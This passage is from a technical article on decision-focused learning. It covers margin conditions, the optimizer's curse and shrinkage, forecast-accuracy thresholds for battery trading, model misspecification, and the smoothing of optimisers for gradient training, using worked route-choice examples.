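$$d(\hat{c}) = \min_{k \neq j} \frac{\hat{c}^\top (z_k - z_j)}{\|z_k - z_j\|}.$$

For two separate routes, the distance to the border is the difference in cost divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The point (10, 11) is 0.71 from the border, and the two errors of 0.6 together make a vector of length 0.85, which is long enough to cross it. The point (10, 30) is 14.1 from the border, so the two errors of 9, which make a vector of length 12.7, can't cross it.

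Anyone can compute $d(\hat{c})$, the prediction's distance to the border, without knowing the true costs, so it is a practical test of whether a prediction is close enough. If the prediction's margin of error is smaller than this distance, the optimiser would pick the same decision for every plausible value of the true costs. Liu uses this test to decide where to collect more data. Extra observations may improve a prediction that passes, but they won't change the decision.

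The amount of data a decision needs can vary greatly. Suppose the driver knows that the back road takes 30 minutes and estimates the motorway's average from her own past trips on rainy Fridays. After three trips, there is a 49% chance that she has met at least one accident, which is enough to push her average above 30 minutes and make her wrongly choose the back road. She needs about 256 trips to reduce the chance of a wrong choice to about 2%. If the back road took 48 minutes instead, three trips would be enough, because she would choose wrongly only if all three had accidents, a 1 in 125 chance. However, when the back road takes 30 minutes, a wrong choice makes her trip only 2 minutes longer on average.

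### Smooth costs and clear margins

When the decision can take any value in a range and the expected cost is smooth, even an error that changes the decision may cost very little. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small step away from the best decision has almost no effect. If $g(z)$ is the expected cost, then near the best decision

$$g(\hat{z}) - g(z^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g''(z^*)\, (\hat{z} - z^*)^2 ,$$

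where $g''$ measures how sharply the curve bends. If the decision moves in proportion to the prediction, halving the prediction error cuts the regret to a quarter.

For example, the best order for the newsvendor whose demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100 is 90, and ordering $q$ instead has a regret of $(q-90)^2/20$. Missing by 2 units adds 0.2 to her expected cost, and missing by 10 adds 5. For any one level of demand, her cost has a kink where the order equals the demand, but averaging over the possible levels smooths it out.

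A choice between separate options lacks this protection. If the predicted difference between two routes is off by 0.1, the driver loses either nothing or up to 0.1. Averaged over many cases, however, the two kinds of problem can have similar losses, because an error of 0.1 only matters when the routes are within 0.1 of each other, which may be rare.

Hu, Kallus and Mao turn this into a formal assumption, known as a margin condition. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap in expected cost between the best decision and the next best, given the features. The condition is that for every $\delta > 0$,

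$$P\big(0 < \Delta(X) \le \delta\big) \le (\gamma \delta / B)^{\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants that describe the problem. With $\alpha = 0$ the condition rules nothing out. With $\alpha = 1$, the share of cases with a gap below $\delta$ shrinks at least in proportion to $\delta$, and with a very large $\alpha$ there are practically no small gaps at all. Exact ties don't count, since either choice is then right. The condition holds with $\alpha = 1$ if, for example, the features have a bounded density and the mean costs are linear in them.

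Now suppose the prediction never misstates the difference between two decisions by more than $\varepsilon$. The optimiser can only go wrong in cases where the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, and in those cases it loses at most $\varepsilon$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon \cdot P\big(0 < \Delta(X) \le \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(\gamma \varepsilon / B)^{\alpha},$$

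which is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$ the expected regret falls with the square of the error, just as it does for smooth costs. Hu, Kallus and Mao use the condition mainly to compare how fast regret falls with more data under separate and integrated training.

They illustrate this with a small problem. The decision is a number $z$ between −1 and 1, its expected cost is $x$ times $z$, and the feature $x$ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The best decision is −1 when $x$ is positive and 1 when it is negative. A predictor that is always 0.1 too low gets the sign wrong only when $x$ is between 0 and 0.1. This happens in 5% of cases, with an average loss of 0.1, so the expected regret is 0.005. The bound of $2B$ times the average error is 0.2.

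An average error of 0.1 does not guarantee this result. Another predictor for the same problem is exact in 90% of cases but too low by 1 whenever $x$ is above 0.8. Its average absolute error is also 0.1, but it gets the sign wrong where a wrong sign adds most to the regret. Its expected regret is 0.18, which is 36 times as high and almost at the limit. For this reason, the faster rate that Hu, Kallus and Mao prove requires large errors to be rare at almost every value of the features.

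The condition also concerns the conditional mean, not the outcomes. Liu points out that unforeseeable accidents on the motorway don't bring the driver's decision any closer to a border, because they don't change the means.

### Picking the luckiest estimate

An optimiser picks the option with the best estimate, so the expected error of its choice differs from that of an option picked at random. An estimate can be the best because the option is good or because its error happens to be favourable, and the second explanation becomes more likely when there are many options.

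Suppose a manager chooses between eleven projects. One is worth exactly 1, and she knows this. The other ten are worth 0, but she only has estimates of their value, each with independent, normally distributed noise that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased. A worthless project wins if at least one of the ten estimates exceeds 1, and the probability of that is

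$$1 - \Phi(1)^{10} = 1 - 0.841^{10} \approx 0.82 ,$$

where $\Phi(1)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1. With only one worthless project, the probability would be 16%. The estimates would be no more accurate, but there would be fewer of them to go wrong. How small the noise has to be depends on the number of options:

| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 worthless option | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
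|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1/2 | 2% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1/3 | 0.1% | 1% | 13% | 74% |

The requirement tightens slowly as the number of options grows. The largest of $n$ independent standard normal errors is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for large $n$, which is 3.7 for a thousand options and 5.3 for a million. Going from a thousand options to a million therefore requires the noise to fall by only about 30%. Routing and scheduling problems can have far more than a million feasible decisions, but many of these overlap. Two routes that differ in a single stretch, for example, share nearly all their error.

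The manager also tends to overestimate the project she picks from the eleven. The highest estimate on her list averages about 1.59, but the project she picks is worth only 0.18 on average. The difference, 1.41, is the disappointment. The regret is smaller, at 0.82, because the best project is worth 1. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this overestimation and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased.

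The proof is short. Let $V_i$ be the estimates and $\mu_i$ the true values. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is really best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_{i'} \;\ge\; V_{i'} - \mu_{i'} .$$

The first step holds because $\mu_{i'}$ is the highest true value, and the second because $V_{i^*}$ is the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the average disappointment on the left cannot be negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, presents the proof this way but calls the disappointment "regret", which could lead readers to confuse two different quantities.

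The difference is clearest when all the options are equally good. With three such options and noise of standard deviation 1, Smith and Winkler found an expected disappointment of 0.85, and with ten options 1.54. The regret is zero in both cases because no choice is wrong. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are two apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The 2006 article printed much lower disappointments for unequal options, which Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed to an error in their simulation.) The disappointment therefore shrinks steadily as the options move apart, while the regret starts at zero, rises to at least 0.27 when they are one standard deviation apart, and falls again once mistakes become rare.

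Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*. He says the curse is that a naive estimate of the value of the optimiser's decisions will be too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad. He and two colleagues described the effect independently in 2007. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses it to explain why the checkout lane one picks tends to be slower than expected.

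The effect is smaller when estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option with the higher estimate usually turns out worse than predicted. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the highest estimate is right on average. A traffic forecast that misjudges the rain makes a shared error, to the extent that rain slows every road alike.

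In a two-stage pipeline, disappointment means that the optimiser tends to underestimate the cost of the plan it chooses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses this bias when the same estimated model both selects and evaluates a decision. Fresh data would give an unbiased estimate of the chosen plan's cost, but would not show whether another plan would have been better.

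### Shrinking the estimates

Disappointment leads to regret when some estimates are noisier than others. The manager's safe project loses so often because it has no noise to lift it to the top of the list. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a judgement about the likely values made before seeing the estimates. If the true values vary normally around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $V$ has noise of standard deviation $s$, the average true value given the estimate is

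$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(V - m).$$

The fraction is the shrinkage factor. It is 1 for an estimate without noise and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose the manager believes the values of uncertain projects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The factor is then 1/2, so a worthless project needs a raw estimate above 2 to beat the safe one. The chance that at least one of the ten exceeds 2 is 21%, down from 82%. If she believes the standard deviation is only 1/2, the factor is 1/5, the raw estimate has to exceed 5, and the chance is about three in a million.

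But a more sceptical prior also makes good projects easier to miss. If one of the ten projects were really worth 3, its estimate would have an 84% chance of exceeding 2 but only a 2% chance of exceeding 5, so with the stricter prior the manager would nearly always miss the best project on her list. Ben-Haim asks where the required probabilities should come from, and the theory provides no general way to obtain them. If the manager picks the option with the highest shrunken estimate, her expected disappointment is zero, but only on average over the prior she assumed, and the proof holds whether or not that prior is realistic.

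With enough similar cases, one can estimate the prior from the data. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves a language model's prompts, each time adopting the variant with the largest measured gain. These gains add up to 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistic. To correct them, it estimates the spread of true gains from the results and shrinks each winner's measured gain toward the average. Because the noise was larger than that spread, the correction removes more than half of each winner's lead over the average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes shrinkage for randomised tests of product changes, where estimates for the changes that companies choose to launch are often inflated.

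If all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, shrinking pulls them together without changing their order, so it removes the disappointment but doesn't change the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) calls this problem the winner's curse when it occurs in experiments, and separates three definitions of it according to whether the experimenter cares about picking the right treatment or valuing it correctly. According to the paper, no single correction is likely to be best for all of these aims.

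Shrinkage also shows what kind of accuracy an optimiser needs. The manager's raw estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average among projects with the same true value. But she needs calibrated estimates, which are right on average among projects with the same estimate. Her raw estimates of 2 are far from calibrated, since the projects that receive them are worth 0. If the estimates are calibrated, and those for other projects add no information about the chosen one, the expected disappointment is zero.

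Calibration isn't enough for good decisions, however. A predictor that gives every project the same average value is calibrated, and the projects chosen with it do no worse on average than predicted, but it gives the manager no basis for preferring one project to another.

A predictor can shrink its estimates without any information about the decision. If the prior is right, shrunken estimates have a lower expected squared error than raw ones, so a two-stage pipeline can adopt them for accuracy alone.

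Some errors do need a correction that depends on the decision. Suppose a customer will pay up to 10 for a product, and the seller's estimate of that limit is equally likely to be 9 or 11. If she charges her estimate, she earns 9 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 4.5. If she subtracts 1 from every estimate, she charges 8 or 10, always makes the sale and earns an average of 9. Albert, Biggs and colleagues (2025), in *Post-estimation Adjustments in Data-driven Decision-making with Applications in Pricing*, study problems with this kind of asymmetry. They keep the pipeline modular by leaving the prediction step unchanged and adjusting its output before optimising. In their experiments, the gain in revenue was clearest with small samples. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) also notes that deliberately biased estimates can reduce a decision's expected loss.

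### A threshold for battery trading

Few studies have tried to measure how good a forecast must be before further improvement stops helping. The preprint *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) does so for a battery that trades electricity. The battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, so predicting the order of future prices correctly matters more than predicting their levels.

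Falezza uses Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well a forecast orders time slots. The correlation is the share of pairs of slots in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the true order. A value of 0.85 means the forecast orders 92.5% of pairs correctly.

The study ran 24,000 simulations of a 10-megawatt battery on the German intraday market, where a planning algorithm revises the trades every 15 minutes. The forecasts blended real prices with random noise to produce different rank correlations with those prices. Revenue rose steeply as the correlation increased from 0 to 0.70. Above a threshold somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, the battery captured at least 97% of the revenue it would have earned with perfect foresight, so better forecasts added almost nothing. The threshold was the same in the energy crisis of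 2022 and 2023 as in calmer years.

The results were similar for forecasts that an operator could use. Three of them had mean absolute errors between 1.30 and 2.75 euros per megawatt-hour and rank correlations above 0.9, and they captured between 99.2% and 99.7% of the possible revenue. Cutting the error from 2.75 to 1.30 was worth half a percentage point, or less than 9 euros a day by Falezza's estimate. A forecast that repeated the previous day's prices had an error of 30.1 euros and captured 32.8%. Its rank correlation was zero, which is surprising because electricity prices tend to follow a daily pattern.

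Falezza concludes that rank correlation, not mean absolute error, is the main predictor of revenue. These forecasts cannot show which measure predicts revenue better, because both measures rank them identically. The case for rank correlation rests on the simulations and on the argument that the best trades depend primarily on the order of the prices. The size of the price difference also matters, because the simulated battery loses about 10% of the energy in each cycle of charging and discharging. If power costs 100 now, the battery should trade if the later price is 200 but stay idle if it is 105, even though the order of the prices is the same in both cases.

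A robustness check also suggests that the size of the price differences matters. Mixing in noise had narrowed the range of the forecast prices, so the battery traded cautiously and lost little money on its mistakes. With artificial forecasts that kept the full range, the threshold rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. Falezza argues that the earlier, lower threshold is the realistic one, because forecasts trained to minimise squared or absolute error also vary less than actual prices.

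The result comes from simulation in one domain. The model assumes that the battery's own trades don't move prices, and Falezza expects the exact threshold to differ in other markets. Falezza also suggests that retraining a forecast on trading profits would add little once the forecast is past the threshold. The study did not test this, but past that point any method could gain at most another 3% of the perfect-foresight revenue.

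## Where a limited model makes its errors

Many forecasts never get close enough to the conditional mean for their errors to be harmless. The third and fourth premises of the 2018 argument concern these forecasts. They state that training implicitly determines where a model's errors fall, and that separate training does this without taking the decision into account. How much harm this does depends on why the model makes errors.

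### A straight line for three kinds of day

A road takes a driver 10 minutes on days with light traffic, 12 on medium days and 20 on heavy days, and the three kinds of day are equally common. The alternative always takes 13 minutes. She should take the road on light and medium days and the alternative on heavy ones, which gives an average trip of 11.67 minutes.

Her model predicts the road's travel time from the traffic level $x$, which is 0, 1 or 2. The model must be a straight line, but no straight line passes through all three true times. The line with the lowest mean squared error is $9 + 5x$, which predicts 9, 14 and 19 minutes. On medium days the optimiser compares the predicted 14 minutes with the alternative's 13 and picks the alternative, which makes the driver's trip a minute longer than necessary.

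| Predictor | Light | Medium | Heavy | Mean squared error | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 9 | 14 | 19 | 2 | 12.00 |
| Line through the first two true times | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11.67 |
| Least-squares line lowered by 1.1 minutes | 7.9 | 12.9 | 17.9 | 3.21 | 11.67 |
| Quadratic curve | 10 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 11.67 |

The line through the first two true times predicts 14 minutes on heavy days, which is 6 minutes too low, and its mean squared error is six times that of the least-squares line. It still leads to the right choice every day, because 14 is above the 13-minute threshold. The lowered line also leads to the right choice every day and fits much better. But any line that leads to the right choice on medium days has to predict less than 13 minutes for them, and the best of these lines have a mean squared error just above 3. With a straight line, the driver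 can only make the right choice every day if she accepts a mean squared error at least 50% above the minimum.

The least-squares line leads her to the wrong choice on medium days because of the heavy ones. Its prediction for medium days happens to equal the average of the three true times, which is 14 minutes. If heavy days took 16 minutes instead of 20, the average would be 12.67 and she would choose correctly every day. She should never drive this road in heavy traffic, so the difference between 16 and 20 minutes shouldn't matter to her, but it raises the prediction for medium days enough to change her route.

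Liu gives a similar example, in which the least-squares line explains far more of the variation than another line but has the traveller switching routes when a feature is about 4 instead of about 1, the right switching point. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's two-road graph, many different pairs of lines give perfect decisions on the training data, so the decisions alone do little to narrow down the choice of lines. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining hindsight regret with squared error to get more sensible lines.

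The conflict disappears if the model class includes quadratic curves. The curve $10 - x + 3x^2$ passes through all three true times, so least squares finds it, and it leads to the right choice every day. Many other curves would lead to the same choices, but there is no longer a reason to prefer them.

### An exchange rate between errors

A straight line can't fit every day exactly here, so improving one prediction makes another worse. If the least-squares line moves down by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its error shrinks by $\varepsilon$ on medium days and grows by $\varepsilon$ on light and heavy days. Each squared error changes by about $2\varepsilon$ times the error, so it falls by about $4\varepsilon$ on medium days, where the error is 2, and rises by about $2\varepsilon$ on each of the others, where the error is 1. These changes cancel, which is why least squares gives this line.

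The prediction loss thus determines how the model trades errors on one kind of day against errors on another. Squared error weights them by their size and by how often each kind of day occurs. The driver, by contrast, loses no time from errors on light days as long as the prediction stays below 13, or from errors on heavy days as long as it stays above 13. On medium days she loses a full minute once the prediction rises above 13.

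Lowering the line by 1.1 minutes raises the combined squared error on light and heavy days from 2 to 8.82 and reduces the squared error on medium days from 4 to 0.81. The total squared error rises, but the change saves the driver a minute on medium days and adds no time on the others.

A different measure of accuracy would set a different rate, but not necessarily hers. The line with the lowest mean absolute error predicts 10, 15 and 20 minutes. It is exact on light and heavy days, but if she follows it, she still goes the wrong way on medium days.

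She could fix this by hand by counting every medium day five times during training. Least squares would then give roughly the lowered line, with predictions of 7.9, 12.9 and 17.9 minutes. Any weight above four would work. But to choose the weight, she needs to know the alternative's travel time and the shape of the error, and nobody could do this by inspection in a problem with thousands of roads. Wilder and colleagues say that such hand-tuning is difficult and error-prone, and that modellers often skip it. The weights would make no difference with the quadratic curve, because it fits every day exactly.

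Least squares ignores the decision, as the fourth premise states, but this doesn't always lead the driver to the wrong choice. If the alternative took 15 minutes, the least-squares line would lead to the right choice on all three kinds of day. An error in the predicted time makes her choose the slower option only if the alternative's time lies between the predicted time and the true one. For the least-squares line, this happens when the alternative takes between 9 and 10 minutes, between 12 and 14, or between 19 and 20.

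For some drivers, squared error even sets the right exchange rate. Suppose the alternative's travel time $T$ changes daily and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $L$ minutes, and the driver can look it up before she leaves. If the model predicts $p$ for the road and the true time is $m$, she chooses wrongly only when $T$ is between the two, and then she loses the difference between $T$ and $m$. Her average loss is

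$$\frac{1}{L}\int_{p}^{m} (m - T)\,dT = \frac{(m-p)^2}{2L},$$

which is proportional to the squared error. With $L = 30$, the least-squares line costs her 2 seconds a day on average, and the line that predicts 10, 12 and 14 minutes costs her 12 seconds. The least-squares line is now the best of all straight lines for her decisions. Squared error therefore suits a forecast that serves many different choices, with no particular threshold more likely than another. It can be a poor fit for someone who always faces the same one.

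### Which imperfections create the conflict

A model can make errors because the outcome is partly random, because there is too little data, or because the model class is too small to contain the true relationship.

Randomness alone does not create a conflict when costs are linear. It adds the same amount to every predictor's mean squared error, as the accidents on rainy Fridays do, so training cannot move this part of the error from one day to another. If the road's travel times varied around their averages, the quadratic curve would still lead to the best choice.

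A missing input has the same effect. If the driver can't find out how heavy the traffic is, the best forecast is 14 minutes every day, and she always takes the alternative. Knowing the traffic would save her 1.33 minutes a day on average. Training the model on her decisions wouldn't recover any of that time, because she would still take the alternative every day.

A shortage of data leads to wrong decisions, as it did for the driver who averaged only a few rainy Fridays, but here decision-focused training would make the same mistakes as separate training. The quadratic curve can match any three averages, so when fitted by least squares it predicts the average recorded trip time for each kind of day. The optimiser then compares that average with 13. Decision-focused training on the same records would pick whichever option was faster on average in those records, which is the same comparison.

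If the model class is limited but still contains the truth, separate training and decision-focused training can make different errors. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub and Lam, 2023) proves that, for a broad range of nonlinear problems, separate training then has lower regret once there is enough data. So noisy, limited data do not by themselves favour decision-focused training.

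A class that is too small is different because more data doesn't help. With a million recorded trips, the least-squares line would still predict 14 minutes for medium days, only with more confidence. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, define a quantity that measures the resulting loss. Let $v(\theta)$ be the expected true cost of the decisions that a model with parameters $\theta$ leads to. Let $\theta^{\text{fit}}$ be the parameters that fit best given unlimited data, and $\theta^*$ those that lead to the cheapest decisions. The loss is

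$$\delta = v(\theta^{\text{fit}}) - v(\theta^*).$$

Elmachtoub and colleagues measure fit by likelihood, but the definition works equally well for squared error. For the driver, $\delta$ is 12 minus 11.67 minutes, or 20 seconds a day.

Even with unlimited data, decision-focused training can reduce regret by at most $\delta$. In the driver's case $\delta$ is the whole regret, because some straight lines lead to perfect decisions. No straight line would do so if the city opened an extra lane in heavy traffic, so that the road took 10 minutes on light days, 16 on medium days and 11 on heavy ones. The driver should then take the road on light and heavy days, but a straight line can't be below 13 at both ends and above 13 in the middle. With the least-squares line, she takes the road every day and her average regret is 1 minute. With the best line for her decisions, she takes it only on light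 days and her average regret is 40 seconds. Changing the training goal therefore saves an average of 20 seconds a day, while fitting a quadratic curve by ordinary least squares saves the full minute.

$\delta$ can be zero even when the model class is misspecified. For example, if the alternative takes 15 minutes, the straight line is as wrong about the road as before, but $\delta$ is zero. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore use a separate quantity for the distance between the model class and the true distribution.

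*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies how the direction of misspecification affects decisions when costs are nonlinear. Some departures from the model change the decision far less than noise in the data does. These include departures that a slight change in the model's parameters could imitate.

Lan and colleagues also compare the size of the misspecification with the sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ observations. If the misspecification is much smaller than the noise, separate fitting has the lower regret. If it is much larger, fitting to the decision does better. When the two are of similar size, neither method is better in general. A slightly wrong model may therefore be harmless with 100 observations but worth correcting with a million, because the noise is then much smaller relative to the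 model's error.

The third premise should therefore be read more narrowly than it is worded. Every model makes errors on hard tasks, but a lasting choice about where to put them arises only when the model class is too small. In practice it often is, sometimes on purpose, because a small class needs less data and is easier to understand. In simulated shortest-path problems, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the benefit of decision-focused training generally grew as the model became more misspecified.

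### The experiments of 2018

Wilder and colleagues tested their argument on three tasks. In budget allocation, an advertiser chooses a fixed number of channels from 100 to reach as many of 500 customers as possible. If $\theta_{uv}$ is the probability that channel $u$ reaches customer $v$, the expected number of customers reached by a set of channels $S$ is

$$\sum_{v} \Big( 1 - \prod_{u \in S} (1 - \theta_{uv}) \Big).$$

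The model has to predict these probabilities. The task is synthetic. Wilder and colleagues took the links between channels and customers from records of advertisers' bids on Yahoo. They drew the probabilities at random, then passed each channel's probabilities through a random neural network to produce that channel's features.

The second task, matching, uses 2,708 scientific papers, split into 27 groups of about 100, with each group divided into two sides. The model uses the words in each paper to predict which papers on opposite sides are linked by a citation. The optimiser then pairs the papers, and the score is the number of pairs with a real citation between them.

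In the third task, recommendation, the optimiser picks a few films from 100 so that together they feature as many as possible of 500 well-represented actors. The model must use the ratings of 2,113 users to predict which actors appear in each film.

For each task, Wilder and colleagues trained a one-layer and a two-layer network, each in two ways. One version minimised a standard prediction loss, and the other learned from the quality of the decisions, with a smoothed version of the optimiser replacing the real one during training. They also tested a two-stage pipeline with a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Their method relies on gradients, so it could not train the forest on decisions. The results below are averages over 30 random splits of the data, and the advertiser and the recommender each make 10 picks. AUC is the probability that the model ranks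 a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Customers reached | Squared error × 1,000 | Citations matched | AUC | Actors covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, decision-focused | 72.6 | 8.67 | 2.50 | 0.501 | 29.8 | 0.593 |
| Two layers, decision-focused | 67.6 | 17.12 | 6.15 | 0.560 | 26.3 | 0.577 |
| One layer, two-stage | 45.6 | 0.50 | 2.99 | 0.499 | 8.4 | 0.389 |
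| Two layers, two-stage | 18.9 | 0.53 | 3.49 | 0.498 | 22.8 | 0.674 |
| Random forest, two-stage | 72.4 | 0.35 | 3.66 | 0.500 | 15.7 | 0.500 |
| Random choice | 18.9 | | 2.45 | | 16.2 | |

A decision-focused network performed best in every task. In matching, the best one found 6.15 citations per group, 68% more than the best two-stage method, a random forest, which found 3.66. In recommendation, the one-layer network covered 31% more actors than the best two-stage method, although that method had the higher AUC.

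In budget allocation, however, the random forest tied with the best network. The difference of 0.2 customers is well within the margin of error, and the two also performed equally well with 5 and with 20 channels. Wilder and colleagues explain that the features in this task contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities almost perfectly. They had conceded that the pipeline is justified in this case, and their experiment supports that. It also shows that a better predictor, trained for accuracy alone, remedied the poor results of the two-stage networks as well as training on decisions did.

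The two tied methods made very different predictions. The squared error of the decision-focused network was about 24 times that of the random forest. Wilder and colleagues could see no resemblance to the truth in a picture of the network's predictions for one case. They also added up each channel's predicted probabilities over all customers, which gives a rough measure of the channel's value. The network put every total at 13 or more, while most of the true totals were below 1. But its totals rose and fell closely with the true ones, with an $r^2$ (the share of variation that a straight-line relationship explains) of 0.94. The same network trained for accuracy had an $r^2$ of 0.64.

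Adding 13 to every channel's total greatly increases the squared error but doesn't change which ten channels have the highest totals. The accuracy-trained network got the near-worthless channels about right, and these dominate the squared error because there are so many of them. It was worse at picking out the few valuable ones. The road example involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Wilder and colleagues saw the same pattern in the other two tasks, though less clearly.

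### How much the experiments prove

Several of the two-stage networks performed very poorly. In budget allocation, the two-layer network did no better than random choice with 5, 10 or 20 channels, even though the features were nearly perfect. In recommendation, the one-layer network covered about half as many actors as random choice, and its AUC of 0.389 means that reversing its ranking would have improved it. Errors that fell in unfortunate places might explain some of this, but training might also have failed to find a good model within the class. Wilder and colleagues used the same training algorithm and learning rate for every network, and settings that suit one loss may not suit another. A large gain over a network that performs at chance doesn't show how much decision-focused training would improve a competent pipeline.

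Comparing the best method of each kind also mixes up the effects of the training goal and the model type, since only the two-stage side could use the random forest. Comparing the same network under both training goals avoids this, and the gain then varies widely. In recommendation, decision-focused training more than tripled the one-layer network's score but improved the two-layer network's by only 15%. In matching, the one-layer network scored 2.99 with ordinary training but 2.50 with decision-focused training, close to the 2.45 for random choice. A limited model evidently has to be capable of some useful predictions before changing the training goal can produce them.

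Another problem could have contributed to the gap in two of the tasks, budget allocation and recommendation. Their objectives multiply predicted probabilities, because two channels may reach the same customer and two films may share an actor. As with orders and travel times, exact means are then guaranteed to be enough only if the unknowns are independent given the features. If the same actors tend to appear in several films together, a two-stage pipeline could make suboptimal decisions even with perfect means. The experiments also did not include a two-stage model trained to predict each channel's total directly, which would have been a simple way to train for accuracy on the quantity the advertiser needs.

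Matching avoids this problem because its objective is linear, and it uses real data. With the same two-layer network, training on decisions found 6.15 citations and training on accuracy found 3.49. The accuracy-trained network had a much better cross-entropy (0.223 against 0.689), a loss that penalises confident wrong probabilities. But its AUC was 0.498, so it had apparently learned that citations are rare and nothing about which papers cite each other. The fourth premise may explain this, since a loss averaged over thousands of pairs mostly reflects the pairs without a citation. The network may also have needed different settings or more data. The decision-focused network had the highest AUC of all the methods in this task, 0.560, so by that measure of accuracy it made better decisions because it was the better predictor.

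## Training the predictor on the quality of decisions

Decision-focused training usually relies on gradient descent, the method by which neural networks and many other predictors learn. The algorithm calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. This works for squared error because its slope shows which direction to move, but the cost of a decision often has no slope.

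### Why the gradient vanishes

The driver's road takes 10, 12 or 20 minutes depending on traffic, while the alternative always takes 13. On medium days the least-squares line predicts 14 minutes for her road, so she picks the alternative and loses a minute. Lowering the prediction to 13.9 or 13.1 doesn't change her choice. Her loss stays at 1 until the prediction drops below 13, then falls straight to 0. The slope of the loss is therefore zero at 14, so gradient descent leaves the line where it is.

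The chain rule shows where the slope gets lost. Let $\omega$ be the model's parameters, $\hat{c}$ the predicted costs, $\hat{z}$ the decision and $L$ its true cost. Then

$$\frac{dL}{d\omega} = \frac{dL}{d\hat{z}} \cdot \frac{d\hat{z}}{d\hat{c}} \cdot \frac{d\hat{c}}{d\omega}.$$

The left factor measures how the true cost responds to the decision, and the right factor measures how the predictions respond to the parameters. Both are easy to compute. The middle factor measures how the decision responds to the predictions. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) explains that in linear problems this factor is zero inside each decision region and undefined at the borders. The product is therefore zero or undefined too. More training data doesn't help, because it only replaces one large step with many small ones, and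 the gradient is still zero between them.

Trying many lines works for a model with two parameters, but not for larger models. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that minimising hindsight regret is hard in general, because it includes as a special case the problem of sorting cases into two classes with as few mistakes as possible. For many model classes, no efficient algorithm for that problem is known.

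When costs are smooth, the best decision usually changes gradually with the prediction, so Donti and colleagues could differentiate directly through their optimiser. In linear and combinatorial problems, the best decision can jump as the prediction changes, so training needs an indirect method.

### Smoothing the optimiser

Wilder and colleagues change the optimisation problem during training. They allow fractional decisions, which turns the discrete problem into a continuous one called its relaxation, and they add a small quadratic penalty that favours mixtures. Suppose the driver can split her trips, taking the road on a fraction $z$ of days and the alternative on the rest. If the model predicts $p$ minutes for the road, the smoothed optimiser minimises

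$$p z + 13(1-z) + \gamma\left[z^2 + (1-z)^2\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{13 - p}{4\gamma},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, she always takes the road if $p$ is below 11, never takes it if $p$ is above 15, and in between takes it less often as $p$ rises. At a prediction of 14 she takes it a quarter of the time.

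On medium days the true cost is $12z + 13(1-z)$, which falls by 1 for each unit increase in $z$. The fraction $z$ falls by 1/4 for each extra predicted minute. The prediction is $a + bx$ with $x = 1$, so it rises by 1 for each unit increase in $a$ or $b$. The chain rule therefore gives a derivative of the cost with respect to each parameter of $(-1) \times (-1/4) \times 1 = 1/4$, so reducing either parameter reduces the cost.

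On light and heavy days the least-squares line predicts 9 and 19 minutes, well outside the range from 11 to 15, so these days don't affect training at first. Training lowers the line until the prediction for heavy days reaches 15, when those days start to counteract the lowering. If the steps are small, the line settles at $7 + 4x$. It predicts 7, 11 and 15 minutes and leads to the right choice every day.

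Larger problems have no such simple formula for the decision, but they do have optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. If the constraints are $Az \le b$, these are

$$\hat{c} + 2\gamma z + A^\top \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda_i (Az - b)_i = 0 \text{ for every constraint } i,$$

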